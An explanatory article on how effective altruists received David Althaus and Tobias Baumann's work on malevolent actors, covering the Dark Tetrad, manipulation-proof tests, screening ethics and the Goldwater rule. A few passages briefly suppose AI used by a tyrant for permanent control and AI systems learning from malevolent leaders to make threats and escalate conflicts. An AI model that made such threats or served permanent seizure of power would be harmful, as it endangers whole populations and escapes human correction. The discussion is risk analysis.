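# Reception and criticism of David Althaus's work on malevolent actors

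## What did Althaus and Baumann argue in 2020, and how was it first received?

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann are researchers in the effective altruism movement who are particularly interested in preventing suffering on a very large scale. On 29 April 2020 they published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They argued that people with strongly malevolent traits who gain power endanger humanity's long-term future, and that effective altruists should look for ways to reduce their influence. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group formed earlier that year to work on such suffering, funded Althaus's work on it. By that autumn, Baumann was with the Center for Reducing Suffering.

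Effective altruists try to find and then fund or carry out the work that does the most good with a given amount of money or time. They call a problem they might take on, such as malaria or factory farming, a cause area. They usually compare cause areas by size, by how much further effort would achieve, and by how few people already work on them. Many are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists worry about existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and some also worry about suffering risks (s-risks), meaning suffering on an astronomical scale. A tyrant who kills millions is a catastrophe on anybody's view, but to make tyrants a longtermist cause area, Althaus and Baumann also had to argue that the damage could outlast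 the tyrant.

### Malevolence, the Dark Tetrad and the Dark Factor

In ordinary English a malevolent person wishes others harm. Althaus and Baumann use the word more widely, for a lasting tendency to disregard other people's well-being or to want to harm it, and they describe that tendency through four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
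- Narcissism: an inflated view of oneself, a constant need for admiration, little empathy, and an obsession with power or fame.
- Psychopathy: boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt, together with antisocial behaviour that can extend to violence and crime.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

The first three make up the better-known Dark Triad. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, and low on altruism, humility and honesty. Moshagen and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a single Dark Factor, or D, underlies this pattern. Psychologists similarly posit general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest. D also covers egoism, spitefulness and moral disengagement (the habit of excusing oneself from moral standards).

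Althaus and Baumann treat these traits as a matter of degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but very few kill old friends to consolidate power or enjoy watching torture. They reserve the word "malevolent" for these few, who have at least some "highly elevated" traits, but they don't give a cutoff score.

Althaus and Baumann also rejected a simpler definition. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen had attributed human evil to "zero degrees of empathy", but some psychopaths read other people extremely well, while autistic people often have less of certain kinds of empathy and are no more malevolent than average. A commenter suggested that the problem is low affective empathy (responding to another's feelings) rather than low cognitive empathy (understanding them). Althaus and Baumann agreed that the distinction mattered but still preferred D, because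 low affective empathy also occurs in conditions such as schizophrenia and ADHD that pose no substantial danger to others. A follow-up of October 2024, *What is malevolence?*, distinguishes the malevolent tendency from malevolent behaviour, which it defines as behaviour that harms others' well-being or fails to protect it.

### From dictators to the long-term future

Althaus and Baumann begin with whether malevolent people gain power, since without it they can do little to the long-term future. They name Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and several others, though these examples don't show how often it happens. They also cite studies of business, military and political leaders, but conclude only that people with elevated dark traits "might even be overrepresented" among them. As an explanation, they say that narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power and fame,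 and that the same traits may help in getting them. Political instability and lawlessness increase this advantage, since anyone reluctant to murder or betray a rival will probably lose to someone who isn't.

Althaus and Baumann next note that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were directly involved in the Holocaust, the Great Leap Forward and the Great Terror, and they point to personal cruelty as well as political ruthlessness: Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Hitler ordered a film of the deaths of the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944. They infer from such cases that an autocrat's malevolence correlates with the harm that occurs under his rule. They concede that historians and journalists may see more malevolence in a leader because they know how many people died, and may overlook it in leaders who did good. They also concede that something else, such as political instability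 or an extremist ideology, may better explain the atrocities. The first problem is harder to solve, since nobody can now assess Stalin's personality without knowing what he did.

Althaus and Baumann answer the second by comparing leaders. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm. Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain rose to power in rather autocratic systems and, in Althaus and Baumann's judgment, governed comparatively well. The two add that psychopathy predicts murder, including planned murder, so it would be odd if it played no part in mass murder. This evidence doesn't separate a ruler's personality from his circumstances (Khrushchev took over a country exhausted by the Terror and a world war), but they conclude only that leaders' traits can plausibly make a substantial difference, at the very least in autocracies, alongside economic,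 institutional and ideological forces. They grant that fanatical ideologies have plausibly done more to shape history than anyone's personality. They chose to focus on personality because tens of millions of people already oppose those ideologies or work for political stability, and have probably found many of the best opportunities.

Althaus and Baumann also speculate that the harm malevolent leaders do can outlast their regimes. They suggest that without Mao and Stalin, a communist China would have been less likely and relations between the great powers might be better today, although the Second World War may also have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations. Because such counterfactuals can't be observed, they look instead at conditions that tend to make futures worse, and conjecture that malevolent leaders aggravate them. Such leaders might spread extremism, start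 wars between great powers, act recklessly in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, weaken public institutions through corruption and censorship, or make a global totalitarian regime more likely. Much of the support consists of correlations, such as that between psychopathy and risk-taking. They also cite a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. They call the evidence for these links "fairly weak" and say they are "only somewhat confident".

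The longtermist case depends most on the last step of the argument, which concerns advanced technology. Death has so far limited how long any tyrant could rule. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with artificial intelligence that did what its owner wanted and the technology to escape death by copying his mind onto a computer. Such a ruler could permanently control the Earth and, in time, much more. That would be an existential risk, because no better future could follow, and an s-risk, because nobody would remain who could restrain a sadistic ruler.

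Lesser disasters are also possible. A malevolent person running an AI project might ignore warning signs. Malevolent leaders may also be readier to make threats, so that conflicts escalate, and AI systems could learn to do the same from them. Althaus and Baumann describe these scenarios as necessarily speculative. Their claim concerns what a person or small clique could do if they had machines that did not exist in 2020, and the record of twentieth-century dictators cannot show how likely that condition is.

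### The proposals

Several of the remedies depend on knowing who is malevolent, and Althaus and Baumann thought that existing psychology often identifies the wrong people. Their example is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard test whose twenty items fall into two groups. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. Someone who scores high on both is likely to get into trouble early, while someone who scores high only on the first has the self-control to build a career and is probably more dangerous, despite a lower total score. Althaus and Baumann therefore wanted research on strategic, disciplined malevolence.

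Althaus and Baumann also wanted manipulation-proof measures, meaning tests whose results the person tested cannot fake, since a clever liar can get through questionnaires and interviews. Organisations would use them to screen candidates for the most influential posts, much as governments use security clearances. They argue that a trusted test could have helped even against Hitler and Stalin, whom many people saw through without one, by turning private suspicion into common knowledge, something that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Without a test, suspicion could not become common knowledge as long as others could dismiss the accusation as slander and the accuser risked reprisals. This assumes strong norms in favour of using the test and wide trust in its accuracy. Althaus and Baumann state both conditions, but a country on its way to dictatorship seems unlikely to meet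 them.

Althaus and Baumann wrote only briefly about politics. They favoured strong norms against malevolent leaders, the promotion of democracy, less polarisation and more women in leadership (dark traits are more common among men), but suspected that people had long since found the most promising measures, such as the separation of powers. A commenter who worked on improving British government institutions thought they had given up on the subject too quickly. The commenter wrote that many groups promote democracy without attending to the particular rules that keep malevolent people out, such as routine feedback from colleagues as politicians advance, elections for parties rather than leaders, less dependence on personal fundraising, and better protection for whistleblowers. Althaus and Baumann replied that they had written little because they knew little about the field, and that they had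 hoped for this kind of comment.

The remaining proposals concern future technology. If whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer) ever works, the first people copied could have enormous influence, so Althaus and Baumann proposed screening them for malevolence. They added in a footnote that competition among the copies might bring malevolence back. They also proposed screening the human overseer whose feedback shapes the system in some plans for making AI safe, and they wanted developers to avoid training conditions that reward malevolent behaviour in AI systems themselves.

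Althaus and Baumann discussed genetic enhancement at the greatest length, and readers contested that discussion. They argued that if people come to use it, they should select against malevolent traits, especially when also selecting for extraordinary intelligence, because very intelligent people would probably gain outsized influence. They did not advocate genetic enhancement itself. They focused on extreme cases. Parents or clinics might, for example, reject embryos whose polygenic score for dark traits (an estimate of inherited tendency, summed over many genetic variants) was above the 99th percentile, which would barely change the average. For the time being, they proposed research into the genetics of these traits and considered public advocacy premature.

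Althaus and Baumann end by acknowledging that fake-proof tests may be hard to build, that selection on personality is probably difficult, and that several of their proposals carry severe risks of misuse. They add that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination, which screening for malevolence would not address.

### Prizes and early comments

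The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran a monthly prize for writing on the forum, gave the post second place and $500 for April 2020. Gertler (2020), in *EA Forum Prize*, explained its merits, speaking for himself and not for the other judges. He thought presenting a new cause area to this audience was an unenviable task. Other writers had discussed totalitarian systems, but he had not before seen a similar treatment of the individuals who might create them. He praised the research into both history and psychology, and said the post would have been much weaker without either. He also liked that Althaus and Baumann had gone beyond "bad people do bad things" to show how such traits could worsen a range of future problems, and that people with different skills could find something in the post to work on. He coined the term "M-risk", half in jest. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours now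 lists the problem as "sometimes recommended" in *Risks from malevolent actors*.

The prize was meant for well-researched posts that inform rather than merely persuade, so it is good evidence that readers admired the work but fairly weak evidence for its thesis. In the comments, one reader called the post "gold", another ranked it among the best they had read on the forum, and a third said they had never considered the subject, but all three then raised objections.

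The reader who called the post gold doubted that sadism deserved special attention, arguing that open sadism tends to provoke opposition and that Hitler, Stalin and Mao might have killed just as many people had they been merely "functional psychopaths". Althaus and Baumann agreed that it was unclear whether sadism is worse than the other three traits, and guessed that Machiavellianism and narcissism had been more pronounced than sadism in Hitler and Stalin. This concession leaves the s-risk scenarios involving a sadistic dictator with less support from the historical cases. The post was also widely read by the forum's standards. Gertler (2021), in *The ten most-viewed posts of 2020*, ranked it eighth, with 5,421 views, about half as many as the top post.

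The post was still well regarded in the winter of 2021–22, when the forum held a First Decade Review in which users picked out the most valuable writing of effective altruism's first ten years. According to the EA Forum, a post needed at least one positive vote to be nominated and a written review to reach the final ballot, and authors could not vote for their own work. A user named Pablo, surprised that nobody had yet reviewed the post, wrote a review praising its "reasoning transparency, intellectual rigor, good scholarship" and its choice of an important and neglected topic.

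Lizka (2022) reported in *Results from the First Decade Review* that the post won one of seven third prizes, worth $500, or $250 for each author. Fourteen posts won prizes, and Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", one of the movement's founding texts, also won a third prize. According to a reader who looked into the published spreadsheet, the scoring gave double weight to the forum's established users, so the result reflects the judgment of committed effective altruists more than that of casual visitors. Lizka's summary of the post in the announcement described malevolent actors as "people who wanted to harm", which fits only sadism among the four traits in Althaus and Baumann's definition.

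## Can malevolent traits be measured in people who want to hide them?

Screening candidates for high office, or the first people to become brain emulations, requires a test that works on someone who is trying to beat it. A commenter on the 2020 post could think of only three sources of data for one, which were self-reports, reports from other people, and objective measures such as brain scans. A sneaky person would lie in a questionnaire or refuse to fill it in. They could also con friends and colleagues, perhaps for long enough to reach power. Brain scans are harder to fake, but researchers need data from malevolent people to develop such a test, and those people can refuse to take part. The commenter also expected people to object that such screening resembles *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed.

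Althaus replied that failing to find a manipulation-proof measure would "certainly be a big problem". He and Baumann had already been cautious about objective tests in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. The few performance tests that hide which trait they measure seemed to them to have low validity, meaning the scores do not track the trait well. A brain-scan test also has to be trained on examples, and the obvious examples are diagnosed psychopaths rather than the disciplined people Althaus and Baumann most wanted to detect.

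### Precedents for testing character

The same commenter doubted that organisations would use a good test if they had one. Psychologists can already test for psychopathy, but hardly anyone asks them to. The commenter had heard that large organisations prefer the Myers-Briggs personality test to the Big Five, which predicts behaviour better, because nobody can get an unflattering Myers-Briggs result. The commenter found it hard to imagine Google making its staff take a test of malevolence, and harder to see who could impose one on election candidates.

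Althaus answered that at least 5,000 American companies were using "honesty tests" in 1984, and that in 1985 employers gave about 1.7 million polygraph (lie-detector) tests to staff and applicants, before a 1988 law stopped most of them. He thought some organisations would also adopt a malevolence test if everybody knew that it predicted behaviour and that nobody could cheat on it. It would work best at the hiring stage, before colleagues have become friends. The figures show that employers will pay to test character and that many applicants will put up with it. But Althaus himself said that people can fake these tests rather easily, and employers who buy a test for reassurance, or to frighten off thieves, have little reason to insist on accuracy.

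Another commenter, from the Czech Republic, wondered why countries don't require a top-secret security clearance for every important post. As far as the commenter knew, the Czech president didn't have one. Althaus replied that clearances are fairly common (some 5.1 million Americans seemed to have one) but mostly detect impulsive behaviour, such as crime and drug use, and would often miss a more strategic person. Clearances are still a good precedent for intrusive vetting.

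A commenter made a third suggestion, arguing that someone who succeeds for decades in businesses that reward considerate behaviour is probably not pretending. Althaus wondered whether executives had simply become better at public relations, and proposed looking at statistics such as spending on worker safety or the pay gap between executives and employees. He admitted that many other things affect such figures. A company's safety budget, for example, also depends on the law and the previous year's profits.

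### Is there a stable trait to measure?

Even a test that nobody could fake would be of limited use if malevolence depended on circumstances. In a discussion of psychedelic drugs as a treatment, one commenter suggested that malevolence might mostly be a bad way of coping with early trauma, which therapy might change, rather than a mainly genetic trait, which would be harder to change. Another pointed out that some authoritarian cultures expect and approve of torturing dissidents. A ruler's order to torture is weaker evidence of a malevolent personality there than it would be elsewhere. Concluding otherwise is what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, which means blaming character for behavior that the situation explains.

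Althaus and Baumann's figures are consistent with both views. They attributed 30–50% of the variation in adult personality to genes, 5–25% to the environment that siblings share, and 35–55% to everything else, including chance events and measurement error. They described this last portion as mostly unstable. These estimates are for personality in general. *What is malevolence?* also distinguishes lasting malevolent traits from passing malevolent states, and allows that trauma or insecurity may underlie the traits.

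The trauma hypothesis weakens the case for testing less than it may seem to. A trait that comes from a bad childhood can still be quite stable by the time the person applies for a job, and a test only has to predict what the person will do, whatever the cause. The point about torture is a more serious problem, because it weakens the evidence from past conduct, which is among the hardest kinds to fake. An investigator who learns that a candidate has behaved ruthlessly still has to find out how other people behaved in the same post.

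### The exchange of 2024

Four years after the original post, Jamie Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, tried to revive the idea of manipulation-proof measures. Harris ran a talent-search organisation and worried about applicants who exaggerate their altruism. He had met mostly scepticism when he discussed such measures with others. He called his own post an "initial braindump" and meant it to argue in favour of them.

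Harris argued that few people had worked on the problem, so the first improvements should come easily. Governments and employers already use polygraphs (77–95% accurate, on one estimate), cognitive tests, personality tests and reference checks. Effective altruist organisations could try out new tests on themselves, and recruitment firms might sell the tests at a profit. An employer could reject everyone above some threshold or consider the result alongside other information. Harris did not think the tests had to be perfect, since noisy screening is probably better than none, though he noted in a footnote that organisations already screen for malevolence in an indirect and disorganised way.

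The most popular reply to Jamie Harris came from William McAuliffe, whose doctoral research had been on how to measure prosocial and antisocial traits in people who are managing the impression they make. Forum readers gave the reply 69 points and the post itself 85. McAuliffe had at first believed that better behavioural experiments and the analysis of free-form writing could make a real difference, but by the time he moved on he was much more pessimistic, and he cited a failed attempt of his own.

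McAuliffe's main reason was that measures that are harder to fake also tend to be much noisier, meaning that chance and irrelevant influences affect the scores far more than the trait does. People flatter themselves on questionnaires, but if most do so by similar amounts, their scores still put them in roughly the right order. A reaction-time test that nobody can consciously control may put them in nearly random order. So the fakeable measure often predicts an individual's behaviour better. More invasive methods, such as collecting everything a person has ever written online without permission, could strengthen the signal, but McAuliffe thought that such an invasion would conflict with the movement's other goals.

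McAuliffe also denied that the topic was neglected. Personality psychologists, personnel psychologists and behavioural geneticists all study antisocial traits, and many have worked on faking. One well-studied remedy is the forced-choice questionnaire, which makes people choose between statements instead of letting them agree with every flattering one. He could see a sympathetic academic taking up the subject on ordinary research funding, but saw little value in career changes or in grants that would otherwise go to other causes.

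Clare Diane Harris, who posts on the forum as Clare_Diane, agreed with McAuliffe about questionnaires, which she considered worse than useless for screening, but she thought most of the value lay elsewhere. Academics may have studied faking on questionnaires at length, but in her view they had done far less on objective measures of malevolence, and hardly anything on how malevolence bears on existential and suffering risks. She also knew of almost no employers that used objective measures, even for jobs that require a clearance. The two differed partly because McAuliffe listed whole fields that work on the general problem, while Harris meant a narrow application that those fields have mostly left alone. If McAuliffe is right about noise, though, that application may be neglected because people tried the obvious methods and gave up, which would leave few easy gains for newcomers.

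Her proposal was to combine several tests:

- Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, could show weak responses to fearful faces.
- Pupil measurements could show whether someone's eyes react normally to distressing pictures.
- Startle tests measure the muscle around the eye to see whether unpleasant images strengthen a person's flinch.
- Covert behavioural tests, like those some police forces use to check officers' integrity, put people in a situation without letting them know that it is a test.

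She also listed functional MRI, which is expensive and not portable, but argued that cost matters less when only a few very powerful posts need screening. She ruled out structural brain scans and polygenic scores because they predict too poorly, and eye tracking and body language because they are too easy to rehearse. She cited pilots as a precedent, since they typically have an EEG to screen for epilepsy before they may fly, though there is reportedly not enough evidence that this helps. This is better evidence that people would accept screening than that it would be useful, and, as she acknowledged, people regard epilepsy differently from a bad character.

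Harris conceded that many of the effects in the studies she listed were "quite small" and that no single method would be useful alone. In a later comment, she explained that pupils interested her because their size is controlled by smooth muscle, which people generally cannot move at will. Some people can widen their pupils indirectly, for instance by doing mental arithmetic, but the relevant reaction happens within two seconds of seeing a picture, and she thought it very unlikely that anyone could fake it that fast. Her argument is based on anatomy, and a trial in which people tried to cheat would be better evidence.

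She described two studies of pupil dilation, both of which she considered too small to rely on. One recruited 82 men from secure psychiatric hospitals in the United Kingdom and compared 25 who scored high on the cruel and manipulative side of psychopathy with 27 who scored low. The high scorers' pupils widened less at unpleasant images. Leaving out the 30 men in the middle makes the difference look clearer than it would among ordinary applicants, many of whom would fall in the middle. The other study tested 73 male prisoners with histories of serious sexual or violent offences, and found weak correlations between meanness and smaller pupil responses. It measured meanness with a self-report questionnaire, which people can fake, even though the pupil test was supposed to avoid that problem. Both studies used men already in hospital or prison, the sampling problem that Althaus and Baumann had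 raised in 2020.

### Asking colleagues

In a 360-degree review, superiors, peers and subordinates all assess the same person. Althaus and Baumann had thought such reviews harder to manipulate than questionnaires, though a malevolent person might charm or bribe the reviewers. Clare Diane Harris at first listed them among unpromising methods. A user named taoburga disagreed, saying that in their experience people with these traits have trouble staying undiscovered and keep having to change social circles, so a review could at least catch the discoverable ones. Taoburga admitted that people would hardly know of any psychopaths who had never been found out.

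Harris replied that she had probably been too harsh, and that much depends on how powerful the person already is. Colleagues won't write a criticism if they think their boss can guess who wrote it and will take revenge. With less powerful people, she worried about narcissistic charm, because an assessor who doesn't know that narcissists often divide opinion may give a few devoted followers more weight than several unhappy colleagues. She was more hopeful about truly anonymous reviews that trained people interpret alongside other evidence. Her view agrees with Althaus's advice to test early and with the commenter who wanted politicians to get routine feedback from colleagues as they advance, but it offers little help with someone who is already in charge.

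She used Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor who went to prison for fraud, as an example of how much close associates can overlook. Her employer, Spencer Greenberg, suggested to four people who knew Bankman-Fried well that he might have a reduced capacity for emotions such as guilt and empathy. None of them seemed to have considered this before, and all of them found it somewhere between plausible and likely. Because they were answering after his downfall, and to the person who had proposed the explanation, their responses are weaker evidence about his character than about what they had overlooked.

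### How many of the positives would be right?

Whether noisy screening is better than none depends partly on how many of the people it flags are malevolent, which the 2024 exchange did not calculate. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for influential posts and 1% of them are malevolent. A test flags 80% of the malevolent applicants (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 80 of the 100 malevolent applicants and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 14% of the 575 people flagged would be malevolent. If 10% of the applicants were malevolent, the same test would flag 800 of them and 450 others, and about 64% of the people flagged would be malevolent.

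Nobody knows the true base rate of malevolent traits. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis that put psychopathy at 4.5% of adults across all instruments but at 1.2% on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. With the assumed accuracy, about 43% of positive results would be correct at the higher rate and 16% at the lower. For narcissistic personality disorder, researchers analyzing a survey of 43,093 Americans got 6.2% when only one symptom had to cause distress or impairment and 1.0% when all of them did. Researchers need to decide whom a test should identify before they can estimate how often it is wrong.

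Clare Diane Harris hoped to find tests whose errors were uncorrelated. In the example, if the 575 people took a second test of equal accuracy, with errors unrelated to the first test's, it would flag 64 of the 80 malevolent applicants again but only about 25 of the 495 others. About 72% of the people who failed both tests would be malevolent, but requiring both would miss 36 malevolent applicants instead of 20. If the same people fooled or failed both tests, the second would add nothing. Harris did not know whether independent tests were achievable. EEG, pupil and startle tests all check for a weak reaction to other people's fear or to unpleasant images, so someone who reacts weakly for a harmless reason might well fail all three. Covert behavioural tests seem more likely to make different errors.

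An employer with plenty of good applicants may find it tolerable to turn away six harmless people for each malevolent one, although this is serious for the six. A bigger problem is that 80% sensitivity is an average. If the 20 malevolent people the test misses are the cleverest and most disciplined, the ones it catches were the least likely to reach powerful positions anyway.

### What questionnaires can still do

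In October 2024, Clare Diane Harris and her co-authors conceded in *What is malevolence?* that no existing measure is manipulation-proof, "especially for intelligent and well-adapted individuals". They argued that questionnaires do worst in hiring, because the applicants who lie are plausibly more worrying than those who don't. Some people also deceive themselves, so a narcissist may sincerely report being a uniquely caring person, and a lie detector would not catch this. A reader suggested the SWAP, which a clinician fills in, and Harris thought it might be relevant in some settings, though its purpose is clinical diagnosis. Clinicians can be fooled too, and the post mentions people with dark traits who reported having deceived their therapists.

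However, the post cites several studies in which people had at least partial insight into their own dark traits. This supports Harris's earlier point to McAuliffe that questionnaires can be useful for research when the answers are anonymous and little depends on them. For example, nearly 17% of more than 37,000 people in one dataset were willing to agree that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them.

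She later analysed a survey of this kind for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which she co-wrote. In it, 3,082 adults in six countries answered questions about eternal punishment. One item was the statement that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. People have little reason to lie in such a survey, but they are paid to take part and have good reason to hurry. The researchers therefore kept only those who passed two attention checks, said that they had answered honestly and gave a plausible age. Respondents also gave the percentage of humanity that they thought deserved extremely happy lives and the percentage that deserved unbearable pain forever. The researchers dropped anyone whose two figures added up to more than 110%, a limit that allowed for arithmetic mistakes. That left 1,084 people, about a third of the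 original number.

To count as "consistent and concerning" on the hell question, a respondent had to agree with it, choose "Forever" from eleven options for how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Random clicking can't explain the whole result, because random answers would qualify only about 4% of the time. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, one of the eleven durations is "Forever", and nearly any percentage meets the third condition.

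When a reader questioned the data, Clare Diane Harris replied that the proportions remained similar even without any of the attention checks. This is somewhat reassuring, though it may also mean that the checks did little to separate careful respondents from careless ones. Careless answers are also not always random. The post suggests that some respondents read the question as "evil people: yay or boo?" and answered "very boo". The survey did not record how long each answer took, information that might have helped to identify these respondents.

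In the filtered Pakistani sample, 51% endorsed creating hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions of the stricter definition. Only 13% of Pakistani respondents had passed the filters, and according to the post, this is its least reliable sample. Across the whole survey, wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a standard sadism scale, which amounts to about 6% of the variation in respondents' ranks. Even among people who answer honestly, the question would therefore be a poor substitute for a test of sadism.

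## Could screening and genetic selection be misused?

Some readers of *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* feared what people would do with a test that a clever liar couldn't beat, if psychologists managed to build one. Althaus and Baumann had already raised several of the same fears.

### Accusers, governments and the accused

One commenter worried that malevolent people would take over the concept of malevolence and start a witch hunt against people who don't fit it. Althaus and Baumann had mentioned that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths, and that people are already too eager to see political opponents as evil. In reply to the commenter, they guessed that better tests would make false accusations harder. They concluded that merely raising awareness of malevolence could backfire, and that researchers should improve the science and explain it to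 the public. They didn't know how to stop people smearing their rivals, beyond good norms of debate and good ways of checking allegations.

A better test helps an accused person only if they can take it and people in their country trust whoever runs it. But accusers can already call someone a "psychopath" without waiting for such a test. Clare Diane Harris has pointed to the opposite mistake. She wrote that the host and guest of one interview were very hesitant to label Sam Bankman-Fried's personality, even after a court had gone through his unethical decisions at length. The two mistakes can easily coexist, since people are quicker to accuse their enemies than their friends.

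Another commenter thought that any research on manipulation-proof measures would help build tools for a totalitarian state. Althaus and Baumann answered that probably not all of it would, but agreed that the risk was real. Such a state might not want to exclude the people the test identifies, since a reliable test of callousness would also help a secret police force recruit interrogators. A ruler who controls the laboratory can also invent results, which people will believe more readily if the test has a good reputation elsewhere.

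Another objection is that it is unfair to bar people for what they might do. Althaus and Baumann acknowledged that a test of innate traits could discriminate unfairly against people who cannot change them, and that advocating it might spread personality testing in general. They noted that selection procedures already favour innate traits such as intelligence. But rejecting candidates for a wrong they may never commit looks more like a punishment than rejecting them because an intelligence test predicts they would do the work less well. One commenter suggested looking at children, because even cunning people don't usually hide cruelty to animals or classmates at nursery school. Althaus and Baumann found the idea interesting but expected many false positives. A child wrongly identified at six could also carry the label for decades.

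### Althaus's narrower proposal

The Czech commenter who had asked about security clearances thought that even a perfectly accurate test would fail unless high scorers had an acceptable way out, because harmless people would fear a bad result and malevolent people with power would obstruct the test. The commenter also disliked the word "malevolent", because somebody publicly known as "potentially too risky to be in a position of great power" might still have friends, a spouse and a prestigious job, but somebody known as malevolent might not. The commenter added that some people with these traits probably wish they didn't have them.

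Althaus replied that he and Baumann hadn't explained clearly enough how they imagined the tests being used. He thought that, as a general rule, nobody should publish the results or publicly brand high scorers. A high score should only keep people out of highly influential positions, such as senator, member of Congress or chief executive of a leading AI company, leaving the great majority of jobs open to them. He compared this to a government that refuses someone a top-level clearance because of a serious psychiatric disorder but doesn't announce the reason. He said his views were still evolving, and the commenter thought this more modest use reasonable.

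The proposal reduces stigma more than it reduces the other problems, provided that nobody leaks the screening results. It also reduces the unfairness, because few people ever seek posts that require screening and those who fail can earn a living elsewhere. However, it still judges candidates by what they might do.

Keeping test results confidential does less to prevent witch hunts. If opponents call a politician a psychopath, the politician can use the test to refute them only by publishing the result. Once several politicians have done so, voters will start to wonder about those who haven't, and confidentiality will offer little protection. It may even help an abusive government, which could disqualify an opposition candidate with a result that no outsider is allowed to check. An independent testing body and a right of appeal would help, but an authoritarian government is unlikely to tolerate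 either.

Confidentiality also conflicts with one of the original arguments for testing, that a trusted test could have turned private suspicions about Hitler or Stalin into common knowledge. This hardly matters for an appointed post, where only the people making the appointment need to know the result. In an election, however, either the voters must learn the result or some authority must be able to remove candidates from the ballot without explanation. Althaus's proposal therefore suits company boards and civil services much better than elections.

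### The Goldwater rule

Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has considered it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and the person has authorised the statement. They may still discuss psychiatric issues in general. The rule followed a 1964 survey in which *Fact* magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was unfit. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine.

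The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017) explains that the rule covers every professional opinion, so a psychiatrist may not declare an unexamined president healthy either. The association argues that such opinions violate the requirement for consent, depart from established methods of examination and may stigmatise people with mental illness. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) says the rule also aims to keep diagnostic language out of politically motivated personal attacks. This is much the same worry as the one about witch hunts. The rule was still in force in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026).

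A commenter on the 2020 post considered the Goldwater Rule a problem when politicians have harmful traits, and recommended a critique by three psychologists, Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam's *The Goldwater Rule* (2017). They argue that the rule is outdated and rests on dubious scientific assumptions. They write that unstructured interviews have questionable validity, while psychologists can learn a good deal from a person's life record and from people who know the person. They conclude that psychologists with suitable expertise may in select cases have a "duty to inform" the public, with appropriate caveats. They noted that no comparable rule bound psychologists, but according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*, the president of the American Psychological Association has also told psychologists not to diagnose living public figures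 in the media without examining them.

Emory University's *Goldwater Rule 'gagging' psychiatrists no longer relevant, analysis finds* (2017) lists biographies, media interviews, social media accounts and the testimony of family and friends as evidence other than diagnostic interviews. Diagnostic interviews give people a chance to create a good impression, which matters especially for malevolence because charming manipulators do best in them. Lilienfeld nevertheless cautioned that professionals who can make a reasonably valid diagnosis at a distance should not necessarily do so, and should first investigate thoroughly.

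The critique is mainly about accuracy, but more accurate assessments would still be made without consent, and experts might still judge a politician they detest less carefully than one they like. Althaus's confidential screening would be compatible with the rule, since candidates would agree to be examined and nobody would publish the results. The conflict arises over leaders already in office, who have no reason to agree to an examination.

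### Do groups need ruthless people?

Screening could also harm the groups that adopt it. Althaus and Baumann described a social dilemma that arises if leaders with some narcissism and Machiavellianism are better at motivating members, attracting supporters and seizing opportunities. A movement that rejects everyone with even small signs of these traits may then lose to one that tolerates them, in which case screening will have helped the wrong side gain power. One of them admitted to knowing several people who seemed to use such traits for good, and to wanting them to have more influence, but added that a supporter of Mao might have said the same.

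The commenter in that discussion added that if dark traits are useful, perhaps only people who have them will take certain risks or make a credible nuclear threat. Malevolent leaders would then resemble nuclear weapons, which no country can easily give up alone. But the commenter also suggested that such leaders might be parasites, better only at pushing aside more useful people and getting publicity, and pointed out that few people have heard of Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers whose caution may have prevented nuclear war. If malevolent leaders are parasites, a group gains by excluding them even when its rivals don't.

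Finding many ruthless people at the top doesn't settle this, because both theories predict it. Comparing how similar organisations fare after such a leader arrives or leaves would give better evidence. Excluding only extreme cases limits the possible loss, because the group keeps nearly everyone with the moderate traits that might help it, but the test will still misclassify some people.

### Selecting against the extreme

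Althaus and Baumann argued for rejecting only embryos with extreme polygenic scores, such as the top 1%, because they thought shifting personality much further could do net harm. Very trusting people are easy to exploit, and some narcissism may help an entrepreneur. But they considered present rates of extreme dark traits far from ideal, and appealed to the reversal test, under which people who oppose changing a trait in either direction must explain why its present level is best. They also suggested that sperm banks could measure donors' dark traits and show the results to customers.

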